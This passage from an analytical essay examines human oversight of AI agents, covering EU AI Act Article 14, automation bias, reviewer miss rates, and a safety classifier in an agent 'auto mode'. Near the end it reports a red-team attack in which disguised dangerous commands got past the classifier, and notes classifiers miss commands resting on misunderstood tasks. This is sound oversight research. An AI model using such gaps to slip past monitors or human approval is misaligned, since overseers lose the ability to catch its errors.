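A defender of Article 14 can reply that the Act combines oversight with other safeguards. Article 14(2) directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. A reviewer who catches one error in seven is useful when the system is already reliable, but is a poor substitute for that reliability. People can also have information that the system lacks, such as that a claimant has just moved house, and somebody must have the authority to act on it. A stop button also helps when a failure is obvious.

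This reply works only if providers and agencies don't relax the other safeguards because a person is watching, and Green worries that they do. Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" offers a way to test this. A regulator could ask what share of planted errors reviewers caught and how many false alarms they raised. Without such figures, Green's objection seems stronger wherever the promise of human review is the main argument for using a system.

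The forum post *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* makes the opposite complaint, that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the difficulties of supervision. Article 14 does acknowledge them, since even the Commission's first draft in 2021 mentioned automation bias. The post's other point is better. People trust a more accurate system more, which makes it harder to supervise, and a duty to stay aware does little about that.

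Anthropic argues that it is too early for laws to prescribe particular forms of supervision, such as approval of every action. The company has a commercial interest in this view, but its approval experiment supports it. Judging by the experiment's figures, users legally required to approve each command would catch few errors.

### Which findings carry over to agents

Most of the older research concerns cockpits, control rooms and laboratory games. The table lists what that research would predict for people who oversee AI agents and how these agents might differ from older automation.

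| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| People miss most rare errors that nothing announces | Supported by AI data |
| They miss more when they have other work to do | By analogy only |
| They lose the skill to do the work themselves | By analogy only |
| Agents produce work faster than people can check it | Supported by AI data |
| People can't check work that they couldn't have done | By analogy only |
| People accept whatever an agent proposes for an open-ended task | Contradicted |
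| People who run many agents at once get less human review of the work | Supported by AI data |
| People can undo most of what agents do | Supported by AI data |
| Another model can catch errors that people miss | Supported by AI data |

The most direct evidence is on rare errors. The testers in the approval experiment missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, and physicians and radiologists often followed AI advice that contained planted errors. The exact miss rate will differ for people working on their own code.

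In the classic experiments on divided attention, people missed the failures of automation with constant reliability only when they had other tasks. Users of agents also divide their attention. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. None of these studies of agents has counted how many more errors such a person misses than someone who watches a single agent, so the claim that divided attention makes users miss more errors rests on the older experiments.

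There is even less evidence about the effects of lost practice. The colonoscopy study involved software that highlights growths rather than an agent, and a change in patients could explain its result. He and colleagues mention the risk that programmers' skills will erode, but they measured only the programmers' output. If those skills do erode, programmers will be less able to judge an agent's code or replace it, because both tasks require the same skill.

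Some of the supposed differences between AI agents and older machines are not new. The plant operators Bainbridge described already faced computers too fast to check, and the reviewers whose load doubled were in much the same position. Speed is therefore a reason to take the older findings seriously, but it weakens one remedy drawn from them, which is to have a person approve each step. This keeps the person involved when there are ten steps but becomes a formality when there are 500. On Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones.

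A more serious difference is that an agent may produce work the reviewer couldn't have produced. In nearly all the laboratory experiments, participants could do the task by hand, and a manual group provided the baseline. A reviewer who couldn't have written an agent's program can't return to manual control, and he may learn nothing from reading the program carefully. He may still be able to run it and see whether it works. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check in this way, while checking a legal or medical opinion may take as much expertise as writing one. The data from programming could therefore make oversight look easier than it will be in other fields.

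Open-ended tasks cause trouble for researchers as well as users. To count hits and misses, an experimenter needs to know which outputs are wrong, and a task like "make this program easier to use" has no single correct answer. The older results therefore can't simply be applied to errors of judgement. But users rejected 39 per cent of plans, which contradicts the simplest fear, that people approve anything they can't mark right or wrong. Users review a plan once, before the work starts, and it concerns something they care about. This may be a better use of their attention than reviewing 100 separate commands.

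The claim about many agents rests on *Comprehension Audits*, which found that the share of pull requests reviewed by another person fell below 30 per cent among people who run fleets of agents. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so part of the gap between them and others comes from who they are or what they work on. The rate also does not measure how many errors reviewers missed.

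Being able to undo mistakes is an advantage over a cockpit. Anthropic used a model to classify nearly a million agent actions, and only 0.8 per cent were classified as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Someone also has to notice an error before undoing it. If the agent's fix makes the label reader confuse 14 and 15, the programmer can restore the old version in a minute, but by then the technician may have spent a month analysing the wrong samples.

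A second model can shorten that month, and the approval experiment is the best evidence that it can outperform a person, though it did so on obvious dangers. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with disguised dangers, the classifier missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were harsher than ordinary work, so the rate in normal use could be lower. But a classifier designed to block destructive actions is not designed to stop a command that is safe to run but rests on a misunderstanding of the task.

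Even with the second model, auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The user then has to judge commands from an agent that has repeatedly tried actions that model classified as dangerous, in a session the user may not have been following.
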